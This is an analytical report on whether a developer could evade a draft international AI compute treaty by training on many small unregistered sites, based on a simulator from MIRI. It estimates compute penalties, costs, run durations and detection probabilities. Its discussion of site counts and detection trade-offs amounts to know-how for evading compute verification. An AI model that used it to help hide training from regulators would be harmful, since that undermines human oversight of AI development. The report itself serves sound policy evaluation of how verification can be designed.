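An evader who trains on uncounted chips at many small sites suffers several of these losses at once. The fullest published attempt to combine them is by Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose staff also wrote the draft treaty. He built a simulator to find out whether a developer could break the treaty's limits using only sites too small to require registration. He estimates that a hidden run at the treaty's threshold for a ban would need about 1.3 times the compute of an open run. For larger runs, the multipliers from his figures range from 1.7, at the scale of DeepSeek-V3, to 20.

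### What the simulator assumes

In the main results, each site has at most the computing power of 16 H100s, a 100-megabit line connects each site to the others, and the run lasts up to 740 days. Rahman derived that time limit from how slowly hardware and software would improve under the treaty. The simulator then looks for a cheap arrangement of sites that reaches a target amount of compute.

It starts with the operations the chips perform and multiplies them by an efficiency factor:

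centralized-equivalent compute = operations performed × η

η = interval factor × compression factor × replica factor × activation factor

The interval factor accounts for the drift between replicas while they train separately. In Rahman's results, the intervals between exchanges seem to be just long enough for one upload and one download to finish while the chips keep computing. This takes 19 steps on 100-megabit lines and 25 on average Chinese broadband.

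The compression factor accounts for the information lost when sites shrink their updates. Epoch AI warns that both rounding numbers and dropping them degrade the gradient. The simulator originally used 16-fold compression, but Rahman raised this to 150-fold after Covenant-72B reached 146-fold. At 16-fold, the sites would have to train for about 180 steps between exchanges, compared with 19 at 150-fold.

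The replica factor, for the overlap in what the replicas learn, is usually the largest loss and ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15.

The activation factor matters only when a site is too small to hold the model, so two or more sites have to split it through pipeline parallelism. The sites then have to compress the intermediate results, called activations, to send them over a slow connection, which degrades them slightly at every crossing between sites.

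A fifth factor, the quality factor χ, accounts for a model being too small for its compute. The penalty multiplier is 1 / (η × χ).

### Results from two sites to 4,706

| Target (centralized-equivalent FLOP) | Sites | Model size | η | χ | Penalty multiplier | Compute of an equally good open run (FLOP) | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 91 billion | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
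| 10²⁵ | 34 | 160 billion | 0.37 | 0.63 | 4.3 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 101 | 160 billion | 0.26 | 0.37 | 11 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | $91 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 250 billion | 0.15 | 0.32 | 20 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 180 billion | 0.39 | 0.21 | 12 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

The targets in the first column do not account for model size, so they make the larger runs look more successful than they are. An evader who buys 4,706 sites to reach 10²⁶ FLOP gets a model only as good as one from an open run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Going from 34 sites to 101 triples the hardware cost but increases the useful compute by only about a fifth.

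Legal thresholds, on the other hand, count all operations performed, useful or not. The 34 sites perform 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly three times the European Union's threshold, and 13 sites would be enough to cross it. An evader could therefore break the rule well before its model was as good as those the rule was meant to cover.

The costs cover hardware, at about twice the price of the chips, but not buildings or staff. The three middle designs use high-memory chips, so their sites would exceed the memory cap that MIRI has since added to the draft treaty. The designs in the first and last rows use H100s and stay within the cap.

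### The 34-site run, factor by factor

The 34 sites hold 544 GH200 chips, each with a rated speed of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision. Rahman's totals imply that the chips deliver 40% of that speed for the full 740 days, or 6.4 × 10⁷ seconds:

544 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 6.4 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations

| Loss | Factor | Compute left (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
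| Exchange every 19 steps, with compression | about 0.92 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 34 replicas | about 0.40 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Activations between sites | 1 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Model too small | 0.625 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |

The activation factor is 1 because each site holds the whole model. Infrequent exchanges and heavy compression, the two techniques that make the run possible on home internet lines, together waste only about 8% of the compute. If they wasted nothing, the multiplier would fall from 4.3 to 4.0. Without the replica loss, it would fall to 1.7.

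The last factor is the limited memory at each site. Each has 2,304 gigabytes, enough to train a model of 160 billion parameters. By the 6ND formula, 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations would train a model of that size on about 29 trillion tokens, or 180 per parameter. Rahman's figures imply an ideal of about 26 tokens per parameter, a little above the usual 20. At that ratio, the ideal model for this compute would have about 420 billion parameters and train on 11 trillion tokens. The evader's model is 2.6 times smaller than that, and training it on 2.6 times as much text only partly makes up for the missing parameters.

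### Why the multiplier falls at the largest scale

The multiplier rises to 20 with 625 sites, then drops to 12 with 4,706 because the simulator switches to a different design. That design has a loss that the multiplier does not count, so the larger run is not more efficient in any way that would help the evader.

In designs with up to 34 sites, each site trains its own replica and exchanges updates with all the others. The 101-site and 625-site designs arrange the replicas in groups, but a large number still train separately for 19 steps at a time, and η falls to 0.15. In the 10²⁶ design, each pair of sites shares one replica, with half the layers at each site.

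Splitting the layers between sites leaves the chips idle most of the time, even when the activations are compressed. A model with 180 billion parameters typically passes about 12,000 numbers per token from one layer to the next. At 16 bits per number, a 100-megabit line can carry roughly 500 tokens per second, but the chips at two sites could process more than 20,000. If the run lasts the full 740 days, each site does only about a fifteenth of the work it could do without waiting.

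Because each step takes so long, the sites have time to exchange updates every 3 steps. In the simulator, this greatly reduces the drift between replicas, so η recovers to 0.39 and the evader wastes fewer operations, but its chips sit idle more.

The penalty in chip-hours never falls. It is about 1.3, 4.3 and 20 for the 2-site, 34-site and 625-site runs, as before, but about 180 for the 10²⁶ run. Roughly 420 H100s in one building, running at 40% of their rated speed for the same two years, could train an equally good model. At Rahman's prices they would cost about $21 million, compared with $3.8 billion for the hidden run. This comparison is a better measure of what hiding costs at this scale than the multiplier of 12.

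### How well the evidence supports the factors

Rahman extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas to models 10 to 300 times larger and to as many as 250 times more replicas. He considers these extrapolations mostly pessimistic. He is confident that distributed training can cross the thresholds, but much less sure of the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Some rows of the table depend on extrapolation much more than others. The 10²⁴ run needs only two replicas, which is well within the tested range, and its model is about six times larger than the largest in those experiments. Rahman may well be too pessimistic here. His η is 0.80, whereas Charles and colleagues found no loss with two replicas at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters. The real penalty at the treaty's threshold could be close to 1.

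For the 34-site run, the replica factor of 0.40 is close to the 0.43 implied by one of the formulas that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results, in which 34 replicas need about 2.3 times the compute. This is weak confirmation, because their experiments are also one of the main sources for Rahman's value, and that formula predicted held-out results worst. The curves they fitted separately for each number of replicas imply no penalty for eight replicas in a model of 160 billion parameters.

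For the largest runs in the table, the estimate probably understates the evader's penalty. The simulator assumes that frequent exchanges greatly reduce the efficiency lost to having many replicas. It gives an η of 0.82 to a design with 16 sites and an exchange every 2 steps, but only 0.60 to one with 7 sites and an exchange every 19 steps. In experiments, however, Charles and colleagues found that the number of replicas mattered more than the interval between exchanges, and the 64-replica models of Belilovsky and colleagues did no better when they synchronized at every step than at every thirtieth. The 10²⁶ design has 2,353 replicas and relies on exchanging updates every 3 steps. Under Epoch AI's rule of thumb for the number of replicas, its η would be at most about 0.22 instead of 0.39, which would raise the multiplier from 12 to at least 21.

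Pipeline designs are also sensitive to the damage from compressing activations. With eight stages, Rahman's conservative values give an activation factor of 0.56, or a loss of about 8% at each of the seven crossings. At 2,000 sites, this would give half the useful compute of his best guess. The 10²⁶ design has only one crossing, so it would lose far less.

Rahman also takes Covenant-72B's match with LLaMA-2-70B as validation of the simulator, but the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison provides little evidence about the size of η.

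The conversion from loss to compute is also uncertain. Rahman uses the Chinchilla exponents, which came from models with up to 280 billion parameters and 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. All the runs in the table use more compute than that, and he notes that the error could go in either direction.

### Data, chip speed and breakdowns

The simulator assumes that the evader never runs out of good text. Rahman acknowledges that this is generous, and puts the requirement for the largest runs at tens of trillions of unique tokens, more than anyone has collected from the open web. Counting every operation with the 6ND formula gives an even larger requirement of about 235 trillion tokens for the 10²⁶ design, 15 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. The evader would have to repeat its text many times, which Rahman expects to lower quality moderately. This is much less of a problem for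 the 34-site run, which needs about twice Meta's total.

The assumed chip speed, 40% of the 8-bit rating, also favours the evader. It is about twice what DeepSeek achieved when it trained DeepSeek-V3 mostly in 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model was harder to run efficiently than the dense models in the simulator, so a fair figure may lie between the two. At DeepSeek's speed, an evader would need at least twice as many sites to reach the same target. An open developer would also need twice as many chips, so most of this increase belongs in the budget rather than the penalty. The penalty rises only because doubling the number of replicas lowers η.

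Finally, the totals hold only if all the hardware is in place on the first day and runs until the last. Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the 34 sites would have a failure every four days, and the 4,706 sites would have about 36 a day. Rahman argues that this hardly slows training, because the sites can update the model when, say, 90% of the replicas have sent their results, and add the late results to the next round. That is reasonable for a run with a repair crew, but less so if the owner wants as few people as possible to visit the sites.

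### Changing two of the inputs

The replica factor and the allowance for model size together account for nearly all of the 34-site penalty, so they are the most useful inputs to vary.

Rahman puts the replica factor at 0.40, and Epoch AI's rule gives 0.50. The 96-replica run by Belilovsky and colleagues suggests 0.67 when compared with an ordinary run using the same optimizer, even though it had nearly three times the 34 replicas assumed here. A more pessimistic estimate could extrapolate from Charles and colleagues, who found at 2.4 billion parameters that the percentage penalty grew with each doubling of replicas. If that percentage kept doubling, the factor would be about 0.3.

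The allowance for model size depends on what the open developer would have done. Rahman compares the evader with a developer who picks the ideal size, although many prefer a smaller model that needs less compute to run. He cites estimates that a model's lifetime use takes roughly as much compute as its training, give or take a factor of ten, so it is worth using more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for use. An open developer might therefore have accepted a χ of 0.9, or even the same 0.625 as the evader.

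| Replica factor | Open developer picks the ideal size | Open developer accepts χ = 0.9 | Open developer accepts χ = 0.625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.40 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.50 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.67 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

The penalty for 34 sites could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 5.8. The replica factor affects the penalty more than the size allowance does, and it is easier to measure by experiment, since somebody could train a model of a few billion parameters with 32 well-tuned replicas.

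The right column to use depends on what the evader wants the model for. An open run of the same quality would have produced a model of about 200 billion parameters, which costs a quarter more to run than the evader's 160 billion. The saving from running the smaller model is worth something to a company with millions of users. It is worth much less to a state that keeps the model secret and uses it for a few projects, so the first column is the better guide to the state's loss.

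### Adding reinforcement learning

Rahman's estimate covers pretraining only. Suppose an open run divides its compute equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and that generating attempts takes 80% of the second half. The evader can generate attempts at scattered sites without loss. Splitting the updates costs it a factor of 2.7, which is 1/η for the 34 sites. The size of the model is already fixed by then, so χ applies only to pretraining:

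0.5 × 4.3 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.7) = 2.8

The penalty for the whole run is then 2.8 instead of 4.3. If the model learns less from split updates and the evader has to generate new attempts to compensate, the factor of 2.7 applies to the whole second half and the total is 3.5. An evader who starts from someone else's released model skips the first half and has a penalty between 1.3 and 2.7.

Like the earlier reinforcement-learning example, these totals borrow an untested pretraining penalty for the updates and assume that new weights reach the sites quickly.

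### Later versions and replies

The estimates changed somewhat between the preview and the full paper. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a preview Rahman wrote in April, stated that the memory cap would nearly double an evader's costs. The full paper, published in May, put the increase at roughly 50%. In both versions, the cap forces the evader to use five times as many sites. The preview also mentioned tens of thousands of sites, but the largest design in the full paper's main results has 4,706.

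Rahman's paper then appeared in July at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers repeats the figure of under $4 billion for 10²⁶ FLOP and calls such costs "unappealing, but not prohibitive". *The Closing Window*, by Rahman's colleague Peter Barnett, says only that the proposed memory cap might be sufficient.

No one outside MIRI seems to have published a critique or an independent rerun so far. A rerun would not be hard, because Rahman has released the simulator with its code. Users can change the chips, link speed, compression, model size and length of the run, and choose optimistic, expected or conservative values for the damage from compression.

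## Converting a penalty into months of AI progress

In Rahman's 34-site example, the evader uses 4.3 times as much compute as an open run of the same quality. How far this puts the evader behind open developers depends on how fast AI is improving. The same penalty amounts to only a few months when progress is fast, but can amount to years when it is slow.

### Effective compute and the formula

Better algorithms and training data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although it includes the data. A developer's effective compute is the compute it uses multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms and data, relative to those of some starting date. A developer with five times the compute and three times the efficiency has 15 times the effective compute.

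A penalty multiplier P leaves the evader with 1/P of the effective compute that an open developer gets from the same chips. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, it grows by G^(t/12) in t months. The penalty is therefore worth the number of months that growth takes to reach P:

months = 12 × ln(P) / ln(G)

| What grows | Growth per year (G) | Penalty of 1.3 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 4.3 | Penalty of 20 |
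|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software under a treaty | 1.5 | 7.8 months | 33 months | 43 months | 89 months |
| Algorithms, 2024 estimate | 3 | 2.9 | 12 | 16 | 33 |
| Algorithms, 2025 estimate | 6 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 20 |
| Algorithms (3×) and compute (5×) | 15 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 13 |
| Algorithms, highest catch-up estimate | 60 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 8.8 |

We use the growth rate of algorithms to find how long better software alone would take to make up for the penalty. We need the combined growth of algorithms and compute to find how far the evader trails open developers who also keep adding chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines hardware, investment and algorithms into total growth of about tenfold a year, which it calls conservative. At that rate, a threefold penalty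 puts the evader 5.7 months behind.

Because the formula uses logarithms, the delays from separate losses can be added together, even though the losses themselves multiply. The 34-site model falls short of GPT-5 by a factor of about 10, which is a factor of 4.3 from hiding multiplied by a factor of 2.4 from having too few chips. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, hiding accounts for 6.5 months of the gap and the shortage of chips for 3.9.

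After corresponding with the drafters, Rahman assumed that under the treaty software would improve by 50% a year and hardware by 6%, while spending would grow by 3%. A threefold penalty then causes a delay of 2.7 years counting software alone, or 2.2 years counting all three. The drafters want to stop algorithmic progress completely, and if they succeeded, an evader could never make up the penalty by waiting for better software.

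The months in the treaty row also measure only how long future progress would take to close the gap. Just after a slowdown begins, an evader with a threefold penalty has a model as good as those open developers had about 5 months earlier, because progress was still fast then. But software that improves by 50% a year would take 2.7 years to close the same gap.

### Where the growth rates come from

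The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The paper modifies the Chinchilla scaling law so that effective parameters and effective data grow exponentially over time. It compares about 90 versions and uses one that predicted held-out results well. In that version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain per year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold per year.

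That estimate covers only pretraining, and it assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who co-led the work, calls this assumption clearly false. He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended the measurement to newer models. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, and related the score to training compute:

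capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the software. Measuring k separately required models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families, with four models each, had enough data. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

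The estimated rate of software progress is fourfold with k from LLaMA 2 alone and twentyfold with k from LLaMA 3.1. If extra compute raises the score only a little, more of the observed progress must be attributed to software. Including statistical error, the estimates range from 1 to 50.

The same data can be used to estimate the lag behind the frontier without separating gains from software and gains from chips. Cutting compute to a third lowers the score by k × ln(3), or 0.18 units. The leading models gained 0.55 units a year, so the loss is worth 4.0 months of progress, close to the 4.9 in the table. The three families give 2.9 to 4.8 months when taken separately, a much narrower range than one would expect from the dispute over algorithms.

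The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher chose a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through their compute and release dates. The median rate of progress across the scores was 16-fold a year. An average using Scher's subjective weights was 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

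Some of these lines are based on very few models. One gives a rate of 30,000-fold a year, partly because it starts with xAI's Grok 3, and a Claude model that needed far less compute came out about a week later. A commenter argued that the results depended heavily on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew that claim but still considered the method unreliable, noting that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. Their forecasts were still similar. Scher expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall by a factor of 20 in a year, and the commenter expected a factor of about 13.

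More of the uncertainty in the conversion comes from the growth rate of software progress than from the penalty. Scher's overall view is that the rate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's review is 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Over Ho's interval, the 4.3 penalty equals 4.5 to 25 months of software progress. If growth is held at 10-fold and the 34-site penalty varies over its plausible range of 1.6 to 5.8, the range is 2.4 to 9.2 months.

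We shouldn't put much weight on the fact that several estimates are close to threefold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools measurements of training efficiency with measurements of the falling price of inference, since the two roughly agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement is a coincidence, because inference has become cheaper for different reasons. An evader's penalty applies to training, so the formula should use only the training estimates.

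### Catching up with others and leading them

Scher's figure measures catch-up, which is how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach an already demonstrated capability. Frontier progress is the improvement, due to better algorithms, in the best capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because we would need to know how well older methods would have worked at today's scale.

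Catching up can be faster because followers know what is possible and can learn from the leader's model. One way to do this is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. The larger model has to exist already, so distillation doesn't help a developer trying to go beyond it.

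To estimate when an evader behind the frontier could match a capability that others already have, we should use the catch-up rate. At 60-fold a year, better software would make up for a threefold penalty in about 3 months. But this assumes that the evader can use other developers' models or their outputs, as the developers of many models in Scher's data presumably did. Under the draft treaty, an evader could copy from models that predate the ban, but once it had passed them it would have no better model to learn from. The slower frontier rate would then apply, and the treaty would probably have reduced that rate too.

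### Whether a hidden run gets the same gains

Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency gains depend on the size of the run. In their comparison, the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 8 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. For runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over a decade may have been about 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year.

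The lowest rate doesn't apply to a run at the treaty's limit, which is far larger than 10¹⁶ FLOP. At a rate of 2.1-fold per year, a threefold penalty equals 18 months of software progress. This is a long extrapolation, however, because the largest experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary transformers. An evader who already uses transformers can't gain from switching to them, so a rate that includes the switch from LSTMs may overstate how much the evader gains by waiting.

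Limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress, so the same penalty would equal more months of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme model in which capabilities eventually stop improving if compute stops growing, however good the algorithms are. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But researchers short of compute might get better at small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

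An evader may also lack methods that other developers keep secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, while shared improvements raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it covers. A leading company that hides a run can still use its own methods, but a state that relies on published work could start with a disadvantage larger than any penalty for splitting the run.

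A secret project can still train more efficiently by using published work. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer text alone made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes alone made it 3.7 times as efficient. Using both made it about 15 times as efficient, a gain of 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, a project would need 29 months to make up a threefold penalty. The largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Patel and Han expect they missed gains that appear at larger scales.

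Some advances change the penalty. If a new method doubles the efficiency of open training but needs more memory or faster links than the evader has, a penalty of 3 becomes 6. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that doubling adds 3 months to the lag. Better ways of compressing updates between distant sites would shorten the lag, because they help the evader more than an open developer with fast links.

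### When the two sides grow at different rates

A fixed penalty keeps the evader a fixed number of months behind only if its effective compute grows as fast as that of open developers. Otherwise, after T years the gap is

P × (G_open / G_hidden)^T

The formula converts this gap into months as before, using the open developers' growth rate. The table starts from a threefold penalty.

| Case | G_open | G_hidden | Lag at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
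|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evader keeps pace | 15 | 15 | 4.9 months | 4.9 months | 4.9 months |
| Evader misses some secret methods | 15 | 10 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 8.5 |
| Evader can't add chips | 15 | 3 | 4.9 | 12 | 19 |
| Treaty slows both sides equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Treaty slows open developers, evader doubles its compute yearly | 1.5 | 3 | 33 | 12 | 8.5 months ahead |

In the last case, the evader overtakes developers who obey the treaty after about 19 months. An evader who has to add compute by adding small sites would take longer, because its penalty rises with the number of sites. An evader who can hide more chips at each site would come closer to the table's figures.

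An evader who can't add chips falls further behind every year, but its models still improve. If software efficiency triples each year, an evader with a threefold compute penalty catches up to the open run's starting level in 12 months and then passes it. If the rule is meant to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach, the date when the evader reaches that capability matters more than the growing lag. Efficiency gains also weaken the rule's compute threshold, and *The Closing Window* argues that governments would have to keep lowering it. At threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would produce a model as good as one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today.

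## Wall-clock delay compared with compute cost

A lag measured in months of AI progress shows how good the hidden model is relative to others. The hidden run may also finish later than an open run, unless the evader adds enough chips to make up for the penalty. More chips cost more, and spreading them over many small sites gives people more places to notice them.

### When more chips can buy back time

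In a single data centre, doubling the chips roughly halves the length of a run until the batch becomes too large. Adding scattered sites saves the evader less time, because each new site adds a replica and lowers the efficiency factor, η. In Rahman's designs with 7 to 101 sites, η is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of sites, so doubling the sites makes the run only about 1.6 times as fast and raises the compute it needs by about 25%. Under Epoch AI's rule, which assumes a smaller loss from extra replicas, the run would be 1.75 times as fast.

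Suppose the evader wants 10²⁵ FLOP of centralized-equivalent compute and stops as soon as it gets there, instead of training for the full 740 days that Rahman allows. His designs then give these durations:

| Sites | Chips | Duration | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 112 GH200 | 6 years | $6 million |
| 34 | 544 GH200 | 740 days | $31 million |
| 101 | 1,616 GH200 | 352 days | $91 million |
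| 625 | 31,250 A100 | 195 days | $441 million |

Spending more shortens the training run, but with diminishing returns. The first extra $25 million saves nearly four years, while the last $350 million saves five months. This is partly because the largest design uses older chips. A site with 50 A100s has only half the 8-bit computing rate of a site with 16 GH200s.

Once the batch has passed the critical batch size, adding sites cannot shorten a run below the time its serial steps take. In the earlier example of a 10²⁴ FLOP run over 100-megabit lines, compressed exchanges at every step take at least 41 days in total. Exchanging every 19 steps cuts this to about two days, so serial steps are unlikely to constrain an evader who has a year or more.

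Chip supply is a tighter limit. Under the draft treaty, governments would locate existing chips at the start and track new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten describe tracking each chip from the factory to a monitored facility, with any transfer elsewhere presumed forbidden. If that worked, the evader would have only the chips it hid beforehand. If it had hidden 544, it could not get the other 1,072 it needs to finish in a year, however rich it was. Under weaker rules it could buy them, but Rahman considers it easy to detect purchases worth millions to billions of dollars by private buyers in market economies.

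### The longest run worth starting

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, calculated how long a developer should be willing to train. Their developer has a fixed budget and must finish by a deadline, D. If it waits until time S to buy chips and start, it gets better chips but has less time to use them. When the computing rate that a dollar buys grows at a rate g, the total compute is

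compute = K × e^(g × S) × (D − S)

where K is a constant. Waiting slightly longer improves the chips at the rate g and uses up the remaining time at the rate 1/(D − S). The developer gets the most compute when the two rates are equal, which gives a run of length

D − S = 1/g

A developer who trains for longer than this would do better to start later. Improving software and growing budgets are also reasons to wait, so their growth rates add to that of hardware:

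T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here T is the longest sensible run, and the three rates are for hardware, software and investment. Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so software that becomes three times as efficient each year has a g_S of ln(3), or 1.10. Rahman applies the formula to the present and to the draft treaty:

| | Growth factor now | Rate (g) | Growth factor under the treaty | Rate (g) |
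|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.37 | 0.315 | 1.06 | 0.058 |
| Software | 3 | 1.099 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| Investment | 3.5 | 1.253 | 1.03 | 0.030 |
| Sum of rates | | 2.666 | | 0.493 |
| Longest run | | 4.5 months | | 740 days |

Adding the plain percentages for the treaty (6, 50 and 3) would give 619 days, which is too short.

A treaty that slows the whole field therefore gives an evader 5.4 times as long to train before a later run would overtake it. To reach the same 10²⁵ FLOP in 4.5 months, the evader would need more than 400 sites instead of 34, if η kept falling with the cube root of the number of sites. If the treaty completely stopped progress in chips and algorithms, as its drafters intend, and budgets also stayed flat, the formula would set no limit on the length of a run.

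The evader loses little by training for less than the maximum time. If it starts later and trains for half as long, it has 82% as much effective compute by the same deadline, provided it gets better chips and software by waiting. Rahman argues that even a six-month run would exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins, but this depends on the threshold. In six months, the 34 sites would perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, far above the treaty's ban but below the European Union's threshold. Crossing the EU threshold in that time would take about 50 sites.

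The limit also depends on whether the developer can add chips during the run. Epoch AI thinks developers can, so its updated estimate leaves out investment and gives 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a formula for chips bought during the run. With Rahman's growth rates, it gives 6.3 months now and about 25 months (766 days) under the treaty, roughly four times as long.

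Developers do not seem to plan this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* found that, across 95 runs, the average run used a chip model released two and a half years earlier, and none lasted longer than six months. It also argues that buying chips late is less expensive than the formula assumes, because they keep their value after a run. An Epoch AI researcher replied that developers mostly weigh a better model against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late, but still defended an upper limit of about a year on run length.

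Both points apply less strongly to an evader. A secret model has no market share to lose, and the owner of illegal chips would find it hard to rent them out afterwards. The formula may therefore fit evaders better than the open developers it was written for.

### Exposure to detection

A longer run gives the verifier more time to find each site, while a larger one gives it more sites to find. Node-years, the number of sites multiplied by the years they operate, capture both effects. If the verifier has an independent chance q of finding each site in a year, and finding one exposes the run, then

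chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q)^(node-years)

Suppose q is 1%. The 34 sites operate for 740 days, or 69 node-years, so the verifier has a 50% chance of finding the run. Over the same period, 625 sites would accumulate 1,266 node-years, and the evader's chance of escaping would be about three in a million.

Doubling the number of sites raises node-years by about 25%, because it lowers η and so cuts the time by less than half. By Rahman's figures, MIRI's proposed memory cap raises the cost by only half but multiplies the number of sites by five, which would raise the chance of detection over 740 days from 50% to 97%.

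The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often verifiers find hidden training sites. The best choice for the evader also depends on when the risk arises. The table applies three assumptions to the four ways of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Sites and duration | Node-years | 1% a year per site | 2% per site, once, at installation | 1% a year per site, plus 20% a year for the whole operation |
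|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 sites, 6 years | 42 | 34% | 13% | 83% |
| 34 sites, 740 days | 69 | 50% | 50% | 68% |
| 101 sites, 352 days | 97 | 62% | 87% | 70% |
| 625 sites, 195 days | 333 | 97% | over 99% | 97% |

If most of the risk comes from buying and installing the chips, adding sites to save time is not worthwhile for the evader. But some risks, such as a leak from the central team, exist however few sites there are and grow with time, so a six-year run becomes the second most dangerous option, and the evader does best with one or two years. The risk may also rise during the run as inspectors gain experience. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) to his model of how secrets leak makes the general point that, when the rate varies, the risk has to be added up over time instead of calculated by multiplying a single rate by the duration.

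Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because the same search method may work on all the sites or on none. Suppose the verifier is equally likely to be able to find 2% of sites a year or none. The average is still 1%, but the chance of finding the 34-site run drops from 50% to 38%. With 625 sites over 740 days, the chance of detection drops from near certainty to 50%.

Inspectors may also find a site without exposing the rest of the run. MIRI expects that they may find evidence linking one site to the others, but Rahman cautions that a regulator may be unable to prove that a site belongs to a network. If only a third of the discovered sites led inspectors to the others, the chance of exposing the 34-site run would be about 20%. The remaining sites could keep training, since newer methods tolerate the loss of a few replicas.

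Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used past scandals to estimate the yearly chance that any one person exposes a secret. His figures range from 4 in a million, for the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, to 245 in a million, for a scandal over the FBI's forensic work. Even at the higher rate, 41 people would have to know a site's purpose for the chance of a leak to reach 1% a year. A site with 16 chips needs far fewer people, so leaks alone would probably not produce that much risk.

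However, Grimes deliberately chose numbers that lower the estimated leak rate. He counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing about PRISM. If only 300 knew, the rate would be 100 times higher. Rewards for whistleblowers could raise it further. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays them 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. But Grimes used only secrets that came out, which makes leaks look more common than they are.

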